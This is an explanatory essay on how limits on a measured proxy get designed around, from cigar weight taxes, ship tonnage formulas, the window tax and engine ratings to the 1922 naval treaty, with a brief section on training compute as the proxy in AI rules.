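# How limits on a measured quantity get designed around, from naval tonnage to AI training compute

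## How a limit on one quantity changes what gets built

Governments often restrain one thing by regulating another that they can measure. Naval treaties have limited the tonnage of warships because fighting power has no unit. Car taxes have been based on engine size. Several recent laws on artificial intelligence impose duties on developers according to how much computation they use to train a model. Designers can sometimes meet the number while keeping most of what the rule was meant to restrain. Governments have set such limits for more than three centuries, and some have held.

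U.S. federal law sorts cigars into two tax classes by weight alone. Small cigars weigh 3 pounds or less per thousand, and anything heavier is large. In April 2009 the Children's Health Insurance Program Reauthorization Act raised the tax on small cigars to $50.33 per thousand. It set the tax on large cigars at 52.75 percent of the maker's selling price, up to a maximum, which is much less for a cheap cigar. The Government Accountability Office's *Tobacco Taxes* (2025) gives the example of a cigar that sells for $50 per thousand, on which the maker owes $50.33 if it counts as small and $26.38 if it counts as large. According to officials and outside experts cited in GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2012), many makers made their small cigars slightly heavier. Between fiscal 2008 and 2011, sales of small cigars fell from 5.3 billion to 0.8 billion, while sales of large ones rose from 4.8 billion to 10.3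 billion, and total sales increased. By 2024 large cigars had about 98 percent of the market. As of July 2025 Congress had not eliminated the difference in tax.

### Caps, proxies and notches

A *cap* is any rule that applies a consequence when a measured quantity passes a set number. The cigar line is a cap, though an odd one, because it is cheaper to be above the line than below it. A *ceiling* is a cap that forbids going above the number. A *trigger threshold* is a cap above which the activity stays lawful but duties such as reporting or testing begin. Because anyone can cross a trigger threshold by accepting those duties, the incentive to design around it is only as large as the burden they impose. A ceiling doesn't allow that option, so the incentive can be as large as the whole value of the forbidden thing.

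A rule usually limits a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for what the rule-makers care about. Weight was once a fair proxy for the kind of cigar. Traditional cigars were large and hand-rolled, and people did not inhale the smoke. Many cigars in both weight-based tax classes now have filters and look much like cigarettes.

A *notch* is a point where a small change in the measured quantity causes a jump in tax or duty. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas Notches*, gives the example of Jerusalem's property tax. In one zone in 2010, the yearly rate was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones. The higher rate applied to every metre in the flat, so going just over 120 square metres added at least 1,682.40 shekels to the yearly tax. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, separates notches from kinks, where the marginal rate changes but the total tax does not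 jump. An ordinary income tax bracket is a kink because the higher rate applies only to income above the threshold, so nobody loses money by earning one more dollar.

Notches produce *bunching*, an excess of products just on the favourable side of the threshold. Economists use it as statistical evidence that people are responding to the rule.

### Telling a redesign from other responses

*Design substitution* means meeting the letter of a cap while using features the cap does not count to recover the performance it restrains. A cigar maker does this by adding tobacco until a thousand cigars weigh 3.1 pounds. Reporting that weight on the tax return when the cigars weigh 2.9 pounds is a *false declaration*. Better inspection catches false declarations but does nothing about design substitution. *Tobacco Firms Save $1 Billion With Kitty Litter in Cigars*, a 2013 Bloomberg report by Edney, describes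 another form of substitution, in which companies made their cigars heavy enough by adding a clay also used in cat litter.

Some cases fall between redesigning a product and mislabelling it. The 2009 law also created a tax gap of more than $20 a pound between roll-your-own tobacco and pipe tobacco, though the law distinguishes them only by appearance, packaging and labelling, with no physical test. One company told GAO that it had changed the cut of its roll-your-own tobacco and labelled it as pipe tobacco, and acknowledged that there was no real difference. This involved hardly any redesign, but the new label wasn't clearly a lie either, because labelling helps to decide the legal category. GAO (2019) estimated that the cigar and pipe-tobacco shifts together reduced tax revenue by $2.5 to $3.9 billion between April 2009 and September 2018.

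Another response is to keep the product the same and move the activity to where the rule does not apply. Slemrod calls a jump in tax at a border a "border notch" and mentions the short drive from Massachusetts to New Hampshire, where alcohol taxes are lower. Cigar production also shifted overseas, with imports rising from less than 7 percent of large cigars in 2009 to 76 percent in 2024. But the federal tax applies to imports too, so moving production abroad did not by itself avoid the weight line, and not all of the shift should be counted as avoidance.

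The hardest explanation to rule out is technical change that would have happened anyway. Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017), in *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation*, distinguish technology-driven innovation, which makes new combinations of features possible, from tax-driven innovation, which repackages features that were already feasible. The United States once taxed arrow shafts of 18 inches or longer, and manufacturers responded with arrows of 17.9 inches. Anyone could have cut an arrow to that length before the tax, so no advance in arrow-making is needed to explain the change.

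In most cases, the effect of a limit is harder to isolate than it is with arrows. If an engine gets more power out of a taxed cylinder, the tax and better metallurgy may both be part of the reason. The timing of the change, the bunching of designs at the limit, and the designers' own records can separate the two.

A new design is more likely to be a response to a rule if it appears when the rule does, and faster than the technology was already changing. Monthly sales of small cigars fell from about 430 million in January 2009 to 60 million in September 2011, and no invention in cigar-making accounts for that. Timing can also mislead, because people can respond to a rule by buying early, which involves no redesign. Sales of large cigars jumped in the weeks before the new rates took effect, and Treasury officials pointed out that dealers had a reason to stockpile between the signing of the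 law in February and its start in April.

Bunching is harder to explain away, because ordinary progress would not cluster products at a number that a legislature picked. But false reporting can also produce bunching. Slemrod found taxpayers clustering within the very small brackets of the US tax tables and read the pattern as a symptom of evasion. A cluster of arrows reported at 17.9 inches shows that someone is responding to the 18-inch threshold, but you would have to measure the arrows to know whether they are really that long.

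Designers' records are the best evidence of intent, when they exist. Pennsylvania sets its own weight threshold for little cigars at 4 pounds per thousand, and its Department of Revenue notes in a product list that one brand prints "Certified over 4 Pounds" on the side of its packs. The tax is the only obvious reason for that wording. Companies are rarely so open. When GAO approached 15 makers of pipe tobacco about their response to the 2009 law, only three agreed to talk, and all three had switched products to stay competitive. The rule is very probably the cause when timing, bunching and records agree, but timing alone is much weaker evidence.

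### Barzel's argument

The economist Yoram Barzel set out the general theory in 1976, in *An Alternative Approach to the Analysis of Taxation*. He treated a taxed good as a bundle of attributes, whereas the standard analysis treats it as uniform, so that its price rises and people buy less of it. A tax statute can't cover every attribute, so, as Slemrod summarises the argument, a tax induces substitution from the attributes it covers to those it leaves out.

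Suppose a bulb that lasts 1,000 hours costs $1 and a bulb that lasts 2,000 hours costs $2.20. Buyers want hours of light, so they choose the plain bulb, which costs $1 per thousand hours instead of $1.10. A $1 tax on every bulb raises the price of the plain bulb to $2 per thousand hours. The long-life bulb now costs $3.20, or $1.60 per thousand hours, so buyers switch to it. The number of bulbs sold falls by half or more, while the hours of light fall by much less. The light also costs ten cents more per thousand hours to make, and nobody gains from that extra cost.

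A tax of 50 percent on the price would not have changed the ranking, since the bulbs would have cost $1.50 and $1.65. Price reflects lifetime along with everything else buyers value, so a tax on price leaves fewer attributes untaxed than a tax per bulb, which is the same however long the bulb lasts.

Gillitzer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a tax line. In their model each good has two characteristics, such as a car's carrying capacity and style. The tax rate is low for goods whose second characteristic is at or below a set level, and high for goods above that line. Buyers who wanted little of the second characteristic buy what they did before. Those who wanted somewhat more than the line switch to a good exactly at it, and those who want the characteristic strongly enough stay above the line and pay the higher tax. The marginal buyer is indifferent between a good exactly at the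 line and one well above it, so the market just above the line tends to empty out.

Even so, the same paper shows that lines where the tax jumps are in general part of the best available system when a government has only a few tax rates to work with, as every real government does. Where the line goes matters a lot, and Slemrod, drawing on earlier work with Kleven, concludes that it should sit close to the low-tax good, so that a high-tax good must change a lot to cross it. The cigar line was badly placed by this standard, because a cigarette-like cigar needed only a little extra weight to cross it. A line near the weight of a traditional hand-rolled cigar would have forced makers to add far more tobacco.

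### Two worked examples

How much lost performance a designer can recover depends on how well the uncounted features substitute for the counted one. Suppose a product's performance depends on a capped input *x* and an uncapped input *y*, and all three start at 1. A rule then cuts *x* to one half.

In the first example, performance is x^0.6 × y^0.4. With x cut to 0.5 and y still at 1, performance drops to 0.5^0.6, or about 0.66. To get back to 1, the designer needs y^0.4 = 1/0.66, which gives y = 2^1.5, or about 2.83. A larger y raises performance above its original level.

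In the second example, performance is the harmonic mean of the two inputs, 2*xy*/(*x* + *y*). With *x* at one half, this simplifies to *y*/(0.5 + *y*). Performance first drops to 2/3, then rises to 0.89 when *y* has quadrupled. It approaches 1 as *y* grows further, but no finite amount of *y* fully restores it.

| Free input *y*, with *x* = 0.5 | Performance, x^0.6 × y^0.4 | Performance, harmonic mean |
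|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 2.83 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 0.95 |

A deeper cut widens the gap between the two designers. If the rule reduces *x* to one tenth, the first designer can still restore full output by raising *y* to about 32. The second can never get output above 0.2, however much *y* increases. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the first example and 1/2 in the second. In the standard family of formulas that includes both examples, any value below 1 means that the scarce input sets an upper limit on output.

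Whether a cap holds depends on how easily engineers can substitute for the capped quantity, and the first results after a rule takes effect are a poor guide to this. Both products lose about a third of their performance on the day of the cut, so an official who looked only at that drop would judge the two caps equally effective, even though one would later fail. The ease of substitution can also change, since engineers with a strong reason to find new uses for *y* may find some.

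Even when designers can get around a cap completely, doing so can cost them money. In the first example, suppose one unit of each input was the cheapest way to reach the original performance, which implies that *x* costs 1.5 times as much as *y*. If *y* costs 1 per unit, the cap raises the bill for the same performance from 2.5 to about 3.58, or 43 percent. That increase might make the cap worth having in a treaty between rivals with limited budgets, but it might be worth very little in a safety rule if the richest developers can pay it.

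### Four recurring moves

Designers facing a cap have tended to use some mix of the following.

- They exploit how the quantity is measured. The tax on large cigars depends on the maker's selling price, so some makers, Treasury officials told GAO, "layer" their sales: they put a preliminary sale at a low price ahead of the real one to the wholesaler and calculate the tax on the low price. The cigar itself doesn't change.
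- They enlarge inputs that the rule does not count, as with the long-life bulb or the extra *y*.
- They stay just on the good side of a category line, or split one thing into parts that each stay there. Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, and the market produced a three-wheeled motorcycle with long benches at the back for up to eight passengers. In Jerusalem, by an anecdote that Slemrod passes on, some people bought two adjacent flats of under 120 square metres each and knocked down the wall between them.
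- They build for a later upgrade. The product meets the number on the day it counts and has room for whatever would have broken it, like a warship with light guns on mountings that can take heavier ones.

These moves need different fixes. A tighter definition helps against the first move but not the second, which requires the rule to count more things. Dealing with splitting means deciding which pieces belong together. The last move works only where the cap applies at a single moment, such as launch or sale, so a second inspection some years later can defeat it.

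### What training compute measures

Most AI rules with a numerical threshold apply it to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers.

A large language model is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict text, which is split into tokens, each a short word or part of a word. *Post-training* is the later training that shapes what the model can do and how it behaves. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

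Pretraining compute follows a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) trained on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten times as much text would bring the total to 6 × 10^25. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

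Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and none of this counts toward the training total. A developer can get better answers by using more compute at inference, and researchers have begun to measure how much training compute this can replace. Like tonnage or the weight of a cigar, training compute is a proxy; lawmakers are concerned with what a model can do. In the two-input examples, training compute corresponds to *x*, and inference, better data and better training methods are the obvious candidates for *y*.

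## Taxes on the measured dimensions of ships, houses and engines, from the 1690s

For decades at a time, Britain taxed ships by their tonnage, houses by their windows and cars by their engine cylinders. Each law counted some features and left out others.

### Builder's Old Measurement

The dues on a merchant ship depended on its tonnage, which originally meant the weight of cargo it could carry. For keels, the boats that took coal out to ships at Newcastle, officials measured that weight directly. Under an act of 1694, commissioners loaded each keel with lead or iron equal in weight to ten chaldrons of coal, or 26½ tons, and nailed marks to the hull at the waterline. A keel of any shape then floated at its marks when it held ten chaldrons. Moorsom, a London customs official, described this method as impossible to evade in his 1853 treatise, *A review of the British Laws for the Admeasurement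 of the Tonnage*. Many keels also sailed remarkably well, and he thought this was because the measure gave builders no reason to prefer one hull shape over another.

In 1821 a government commission considered a similar approach for all ships, based on the part of the hull between the unloaded and loaded waterlines. It gave up because there was no satisfactory way to fix where those lines were. The general rule was a formula instead, which Parliament had adopted in 1773 for nearly all merchant ships and which became known as Builder's Old Measurement:

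tonnage = (*L* − 3/5 *B*) × *B* × *B*/2 ÷ 94

*L* is the length in feet and *B* the breadth. The formula uses half the breadth in place of the depth, which was a reasonable approximation at first. Moorsom gives the example of the *Ann*, a small coasting vessel with a depth of 6.37 feet and a half-breadth of 6.41 feet. An earlier version of the formula gave it a tonnage of 30.8, and it usually carried 31 tons of stone.

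For a ship 100 feet long and 25 feet broad, subtracting three-fifths of the breadth from the length leaves 85 feet. Multiplying that by the breadth and half the breadth, then dividing by 94, gives a tonnage of about 283 (85 × 25 × 12.5 ÷ 94), whether the hold is 12 feet deep or 20. The builder can also trade breadth for depth. A hull of the same length that is 20 feet broad and 15.6 feet deep has the same cross-sectional area as one 25 feet broad and 12.5 feet deep (treating each as a box), but its tonnage is about 187, so the owner pays about a third less for the same space.

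According to Moorsom, builders deepened their ships from about half the breadth in 1773 to more than three-quarters in many cases. His main example is the *Free Trader*, which was 31.75 feet broad and 25.2 feet deep. It was rated at 557 tons but carried about 875. Scaling that cargo down to the depth the formula assumed gives 551 tons, so the extra depth explains roughly the whole gap. *Tonnage*, an 1860 Encyclopaedia Britannica article, cites parliamentary returns showing that merchant ships in general could carry about a third more than their registered tonnage.

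*Britannica* calls the hulls "exceedingly narrow and deep", which is the usual account, but Moorsom argues that the rule favoured hulls that were deep, short and full-bodied, with too much breadth for their length. The disagreement is mostly about what the builder can vary. If depth is free, a builder gains by narrowing the ship, as in the example above. But a hull that is too deep for its breadth will capsize, and once a builder reaches that limit, the only gain left in the proportions comes from the deduction of three-fifths of the breadth, which is larger for a broad ship. This gain is small. When Moorsom widened a 40-foot vessel from 10 feet to 11.4 and kept depth in proportion, the tonnage rose by 27 percent and the capacity by 30 percent. *Britannica*'s own figures fit Moorsom's description better. Ships built after a new law of 1854 were on average five times as long as they were broad,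 compared with three and a half times before, so the old ships were narrow for their depth but not for their length. Not all of the later lengthening was due to the new law, since builders were also moving from wood to iron.

Some owners saved on dues without changing their ships. Until an act of 1786 made the formula compulsory for registration, many seem to have ignored it and understated their tonnage, according to *Ship Crowding and Slave Mortality*. *Eighteenth-Century Shipping Tonnage Measurements* (French 1973) found that the official figure was usually about two-thirds of the measured one, rounded down. An owner who could save a third of the dues by understating tonnage had less reason to build a deeper hull. Low registered tonnage from this period is therefore poor evidence of redesign, much weaker than the measured proportions of ships.

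I'm also wary of the claim that the rule filled the coasts with wrecks.

 

Oceanic shipping became much safer despite the old tonnage formula. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2017), in *Technological Dynamism in a Stagnant Sector*, used Lloyd's List to show that the risk of foundering for British and Irish ships in the Atlantic fell by two-thirds between 1760 and 1825, when the formula was in force for most of the time. They credit stronger decks and iron reinforcement. Losses in coastal shipping stayed fairly constant, however, and better-shaped hulls might have saved still more ships. *Britannica* blamed the formula for ships that could not carry enough sail to escape a lee shore, and the lifeboat charity RNLI wrote in its journal of a "premium" on bad sailing ships.

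### Moorsom's rule and its exempt spaces

A law that took effect in 1836 brought depth into the tonnage calculation, using a few depths and breadths measured at fixed points in the hull. Builders could partly evade it by shaping the hull around those points. Moorsom's system, which Parliament adopted in 1854, left much less room for this because it approximated the whole internal volume.

The surveyor divided the ship's length into four to twelve equal parts, depending on its size. At each division he measured the depth, and then the breadth at five or seven heights. He calculated the area of each cross-section with Simpson's rule, a standard way of finding the area under a curve from a few evenly spaced measurements, which gives five breadths the weights 1, 4, 2, 4, 1 and seven breadths the weights 1, 4, 2, 4, 2, 4, 1. He then applied the same rule to the areas to get a volume, and counted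 one ton for every 100 cubic feet. GG Archives' *History of Gross and Net Tonnage Measurements* attributes the choice of 100 to the government's wish to change the British fleet's total tonnage as little as possible. The fleet contained about 363 million cubic feet and had a registered tonnage of 3.7 million, or 98.22 cubic feet per ton.

*Britannica* was roughly right that builders could no longer evade the law by altering the dimensions or form of a ship's hull, but people then argued over which spaces counted as part of the ship. On the upper deck, the 1854 act counted only permanent closed-in spaces. Cargo ships often had raised structures at the bow, middle and stern, with open wells between them. According to shipinspection.eu's *modified tonnage*, owners carried cargo in the wells under awnings, which they gradually made more solid until a permanent deck covered the whole space. To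 keep this "shelter deck" space legally open, builders left a small tonnage hatch in the deck above, which the crew could not permanently close.

The hatch reduced the dues owed on a ship but left an opening in it. In 1963 the assembly of the United Nations' shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization, cited the closing of such openings "in the interests of safety" in its *Resolution A.48(III)*.

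Governments also used exemptions deliberately. A British act of 1867 let owners deduct the crew's quarters from the tonnage if each sailor had at least 72 cubic feet and the crew had proper light, ventilation and a toilet. But each country added its own exemptions, so the same ship could have different tonnages under different flags. American law exempted nine kinds of space in 1920, according to GG Archives' *Measurement and Tonnage Laws*.

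The 1969 tonnage convention replaced most of this for merchant ships on international voyages. It excludes warships, for which the naval treaties had used a measure of weight called standard displacement. The text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International Convention on Tonnage Measurement of Ships, 1969* (1982) defines gross tonnage as

GT = *K* × *V*, where *K* = 0.2 + 0.02 log₁₀ *V*

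and *V* is the volume of all enclosed spaces in cubic metres. A ship with 10,000 cubic metres has *K* = 0.28 and a gross tonnage of 2,800. With 100,000 cubic metres, *K* is 0.30 and the gross tonnage is 30,000. An opening no longer takes a space out of the count by itself. Some open-sided spaces remain exempt, but they lose the exemption if they have fittings for securing cargo or if anyone could close them. The convention came into force in July 1982 and gave most existing ships another twelve years.

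Owners then turned to what the new formula left out. Containers stacked on an open deck add nothing to enclosed volume, while crew cabins add as much per cubic metre as the hold does. The International Transport Workers' Federation's *Short study on the 1969 TM Convention's impacts on crew well-being* (2012) reports that designers shrank cabins, engine rooms and recreation space, and lowered the height of the deck above the water. The federation represents seafarers, so it has an interest in this finding, and the study calls for further work to measure how much accommodation has shrunk. Deck cargo is easier to see, but some of it would probably be there under any formula because containers are easy to load onto an open deck. Baird Maritime's *The tonnage conundrum* says that port operators were furious about cargo they could not charge for.

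### The window tax

Tonnage dues rose steadily with a ship's size, so there was no threshold for ships to cluster around. The English window tax jumped at certain numbers of windows, and economists have counted the houses on either side of these thresholds.

William III introduced the window tax in 1696 as a charge on wealth, using the number of windows as a proxy for a house's value. An earlier tax on hearths had been unpopular because collectors had to come indoors, whereas they could count windows from the street. But the number of windows was a poor proxy, since, as Adam Smith pointed out, a country house renting for £10 might have more windows than a London house renting for £500.

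Oates and Schwab (2015), in *The Window Tax*, studied local tax records from 1747 to 1757 for 496 houses, most of them in the market town of Ludlow. Houses with nine windows or fewer owed nothing for their windows. Larger houses were charged for every window, at 6 pence each for houses with 10 to 14 windows, 9 pence for 15 to 19, and a shilling (12 pence) for 20 or more. The tenth window therefore added 5 shillings to the yearly bill, when the average annual income was a little under £20.

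| Windows | Yearly window tax | Share of houses |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 4.2% |
| 9 | 0 | 18.8% |
| 10 | 5s | 4.2% |
| 13 | 6s 6d | 6.0% |
| 14 | 7s | 17.7% |
| 15 | 11s 3d | 1.6% |
| 18 | 13s 6d | 3.4% |
| 19 | 14s 3d | 6.5% |
| 20 | 20s | 1.0% |

There is no obvious reason besides the tax for people to want 9, 14 or 19 windows. Oates and Schwab also tested the effect of a change in 1761, when Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows, so that it started at eight instead of ten. In a sample of 170 houses from 1761 to 1765, 27.4 percent had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0 percent in the earlier sample. The later houses were in Wiltshire and Hampshire, so the comparison doesn't show the same owners responding to the change, but a regional taste for seven windows is a far-fetched explanation.

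False declaration is a more serious alternative explanation. Householders boarded up windows until the collector had gone, and bribery was common. Oates and Schwab started in 1747 because an act that year fined householders 20 shillings for each window they reopened without notice. They believe this greatly reduced evasion. But their data still come from assessors' records, so some houses recorded with nine windows may have had ten.

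One estimate of the cost of the distortion comes from a simulation of 1,000 households that differed in how much they valued windows, with settings chosen to best match the real data. In the simulation, the tax cut the average number of windows from 16.2 to 14.1. For every 100 pence the government collected, households lost 13.4 pence of value on top of the tax itself. For households that moved to a notch or were already there, the figure was 62 pence. A 10 percent rise in the price of windows would reduce the simulated households' demand by only about 1.5 percent. They would therefore hardly respond to an ordinary tax on each extra window, but many still gave up several windows to avoid a jump in the whole bill.

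Shipowners who avoided dues kept their cargo space, while a family that bricked up a window lost the light. The two cases were more alike for the government, which wanted to tax wealth, because a rich family with nine windows was still rich. The tax may have severely harmed people's health. A doctor traced a 1781 typhus outbreak in Carlisle, which killed 52 people, to a house where six poor families had blocked every window they could spare. A reviewer advised Oates and Schwab to treat this diagnosis with caution, but doctors petitioned against the tax on health grounds in 1846, and Parliament repealed it in 1851.

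### The RAC horsepower tax

In 1910 Britain began taxing cars by a horsepower rating that the Royal Automobile Club (RAC) had devised. Grace's Guide's *RAC Horsepower* gives the formula:

rated horsepower = *D*² × *n* ÷ 2.5

*D* is the bore, the diameter of each cylinder in inches, and *n* is the number of cylinders. The formula leaves out the stroke, which is the distance the piston travels. An engine's power depends on the pressure on the pistons, their area and their average speed, so leaving out the stroke is reasonable if every engine has the same piston speed. An engine with a longer stroke then turns more slowly and produces no more power.

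The 2.5 follows from assuming an average pressure of 90 pounds per square inch, a piston speed of 1,000 feet per minute and a loss of a quarter of the power to friction. The force on one piston is 90 × 0.785*D*², or about 70.7*D*² pounds. In a four-stroke engine the piston delivers power on one stroke in four, so it pushes through 250 feet each minute. That gives about 17,700*D*² foot-pounds a minute. One horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, so this is 0.54*D*² horsepower, or 0.40*D*² after friction, which is *D*² ÷ 2.5. As engines improved, their real output rose far above the rating, but the tax was still based on the rating.

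A four-cylinder engine with a 2.5-inch bore is rated at 2.5² × 4 ÷ 2.5 = 10 horsepower. With a 3-inch stroke, its capacity (the volume the pistons sweep) is about 965 cubic centimetres (cc). With a 4-inch stroke, its capacity is about 1,290 cc, but the rating is still 10. A four-cylinder "square" engine of 1,290 cc, with bore equal to stroke, would need a bore of about 2.92 inches and would be rated at 13.7. From 1921 the tax was £1 per horsepower, so the long-stroke version saved its owner nearly £4 a year.

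*A Review of Contemporary British Passenger-Car Engines* reports that many designers considered the tax formula a millstone because it almost forced them to use a small bore and a long stroke. After the tax ended, British engines moved towards square proportions, and some had a bore larger than the stroke. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the tax had shaped engine design. Cadillac and Oldsmobile also introduced engines with a bore larger than the stroke for 1949, without a British tax to escape, so part of the shift was ordinary technical progress.

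The tax's effect on exports is less certain. Papers Past's *British Car Taxes*, a New Zealand newspaper report from January 1945, complained that the tax had produced light, small-engined cars for good roads and short distances. It said many New Zealanders who would have preferred a British car had bought an American one because it coped better with hills. Papers Past's *Motor Car Tax* also called the tax a handicap to exports. But these complaints combine the effect of the formula with the effect of taxing engine size at all. The formula clearly encouraged long, narrow cylinders because it left out stroke, but any tax that rises with engine size encourages small engines, even if it measures size correctly. Lower incomes and dearer petrol than in America would also have led British buyers to small cars. The case that the formula lost Britain its export markets rests largely on the opinions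 of people in the trade who wanted it abolished, and they did not separate its effect from the others.

In 1945 the Chancellor, Sir John Anderson, announced a tax on engine capacity at £1 per 100 cc. Motor Sport's *A taxation anomaly which survived the budget* dates the change to 1947 and explains that officials had finally accepted that the old rating was holding back British engines. Under the new tax, the 1,290 cc engine would owe about £13 whatever its proportions. A flat rate for new cars soon followed, which removed the incentive to design engines around the tax.

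Cars first registered before 1947 stayed on the horsepower rating for some years. This apparent anomaly could not affect the design of their engines, which already existed. When the government proposed a flat rate of £12 10s for every car, the MP Douglas Jay objected that owners of old small cars would pay more. According to Motor Sport's *Those Tax Concessions*, he agreed in May 1952 that the tax should not distort the design of new cars.

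The old designs outlasted the tax. The Healey 100, a sports car of the early 1950s, still had a stroke of 111.1 millimetres. Moss Motoring's *Stroke Me* explains that British firms had no money to develop new engines after the war.

### Kei cars and turbochargers

Germany and Italy had taxed total engine capacity from the start, so a longer stroke did not lower the tax there. According to Moss Motoring, German and Italian builders worked instead on getting the most power out of a small engine. Capacity is a better measure than bore alone, but it leaves out how much fuel and air the engine burns in each cycle.

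Japan still limits the engine capacity of *kei* cars, a class of very small cars that are taxed less than ordinary ones. The limit has been 660 cc since 1990. In the 1980s, when it was 550 cc, makers began adding turbochargers, exhaust-driven pumps that force extra air into the cylinders so that an engine can burn more fuel at the same capacity. By 1987 Suzuki was selling a 550 cc car with 64 metric horsepower. The limit gave makers of small cars a strong reason to adopt turbochargers, though it did not create the technology, which was also spreading to larger Japanese cars. The manufacturers then agreed among themselves to cap power itself at 64 horsepower.

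The law also limits a kei car to 3.4 metres in length, 1.48 metres in width and 2 metres in height. Makers use almost all of the permitted length and width, but older cars were far below the height limit, so many of today's bestselling models are tall and boxy, such as Honda's N-Box at about 1.8 metres. Electric kei cars have no cylinders, so only the limits on outside dimensions and the makers' agreement on power apply to them.

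## Naval tonnage treaties, 1922 to 1938

From 1922 the five largest navies limited the weight of their warships by treaty. Merchant tonnage rules estimated the space inside a hull, but the naval treaties used displacement, the weight of the water a floating ship pushes aside. This equals the weight of the ship whatever the shape of its hull, so displacement was much harder to game than the merchant formulas. But it was only a proxy for fighting power, and the signatories had to agree on what would be on board when a navy weighed its ship.

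At the end of the First World War, the United States was talking about building a fleet larger than Britain's, and Japan was working towards eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain was nearly bankrupt and could not outbuild them both. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, called a conference in Washington in November 1921, where the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in February 1922.

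### The Washington limits

The 1922 treaty sets separate limits for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), aircraft carriers, and other warships, and defines a ton as 2,240 pounds (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

| Class | Total for each navy, in tons | Largest ship, in tons | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | US and British Empire 525,000 each; Japan 315,000; France and Italy 175,000 each | 35,000 | 16 inches |
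| Aircraft carriers | US and British Empire 135,000 each; Japan 81,000; France and Italy 60,000 each | 27,000, with up to two of 33,000 | 8 inches |
| Other warships | No limit | 10,000 | 8 inches |

The signatories also agreed to scrap many of their capital ships and to lay down almost no new ones for ten years. Japan had wanted 70 percent of American strength and got 60 percent. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on the naval-history site Naval Gazing, Japan accepted the lower ratio in exchange for a ban on new bases and fortifications in most of the western Pacific. An American fleet fighting near Japan would then be far from its dockyards, which helped make up for Japan's lower tonnage.

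Hughes had also proposed totals for cruisers. But Britain believed it needed 70 to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept, and after a heated dispute the delegates dropped the proposed totals. Each navy could therefore build as many cruisers as it could pay for.

The line between cruisers and capital ships was a notch. Any new warship over 10,000 tons, or with a gun larger than 8 inches, counted as a capital ship unless it was a carrier. A 12,000-ton cruiser would therefore have used up part of a navy's battleship allowance, and for the first ten years hardly anyone could lay down a capital ship. In the model of Gillitzer and his colleagues, products gather at a notch and the range just above it empties. The same happened with warships. Going by declared tonnage, the only gun-armed warships larger than a 10,000-ton cruiser that the five powers began in the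 rest of the 1920s were two British battleships.

The drafters anticipated some obvious ways around the limits. A carrier could have no more than ten large guns, or eight if it was one of the biggest, so a battleship fitted with a flight deck could not count as a carrier. Governments could not prepare merchant ships for conversion into warships in peacetime, except by strengthening their decks for 6-inch guns. Shipyards in the five countries also had to observe the limits when they built for foreign navies.

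### Why the treaty left out fuel

Standard displacement meant the weight of the finished ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition, food and stores, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board". Feed water is the water that boilers turn into steam.

The 35,000-ton limit excluded fuel, so designers of long-range and short-range ships had the same tonnage for hull, engines, armour and guns. If full fuel tanks had counted, a ship designed to cross the Pacific might have needed 5,000 tons of oil, leaving 30,000 tons for everything else. A ship designed for the Mediterranean might have needed only 2,000 tons, leaving 33,000. Even with fuel excluded, the long-range ship was at some disadvantage because it needed a bigger hull to hold the oil. Naval Gazing credits the American delegates with the argument for excluding fuel. Other accounts credit the British, who also had long distances to cover.

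This was a sensible solution to a fairness problem, but it had two side effects. Fuel and feed water did not count toward the limit, and perhaps neither did any other liquid that a navy could describe as not part of the normal load. The treaty also limited a weight that nobody could observe, because no ship went to sea with full magazines and empty fuel tanks.

### British battleships and American carriers

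Just before the conference, the British navy ordered four 48,000-ton battlecruisers, mainly in case the talks failed. The treaty allowed Britain to build two new battleships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*. Naval Gazing's *G3 and Nelson* describes how designers tried to fit nine 16-inch guns and armour similar to the battlecruisers' into a much lighter ship.

The designers accepted a speed of 23 knots instead of 32. They put all three gun turrets in front of the bridge, so the thickest armour had to cover only a short length of the ship. They also made the hull one deck deeper. A deep beam bends less than a shallow one under the same load, so the structure could be lighter. Other savings came from stronger steel, aluminium fittings and a deck of fir instead of teak. The finished ships displaced between 33,300 and 33,730 tons, so the designers had saved more weight than they needed.

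Most of this was careful engineering of the kind any weight limit encourages. It had drawbacks, since the blast of the ship's own guns damaged the light structure and the new triple turrets were unreliable at first.

The underwater protection is a better example of design substitution. Each ship had a layer of compartments inside the hull, behind an empty space, that the crew could fill with water to absorb the explosion of a torpedo. Filling them added 2,870 tons, pushed the ship 23 inches deeper and slowed it by about a third of a knot. The British held that this water was not part of the standard load. With the water included, the two ships would have displaced about 36,200 and 36,600 tons, over the limit. American battleships had used layers of liquid against torpedoes before the treaty, so the treaty did not create the technique. But the British navy tried to hide its way of counting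 from the other powers, presumably because it expected them to object, and most of them noticed anyway.

The United States was more open about stretching the rules. The treaty let each navy turn two unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the Americans found that *Lexington* and *Saratoga* would not make good carriers at that weight. A separate clause on rebuilding existing ships let navies add up to 3,000 tons to each for protection against aircraft and submarines, and the United States also applied this allowance to the two conversions. The navy listed the carriers at 33,000 tons with an asterisk, but they displaced 36,000.

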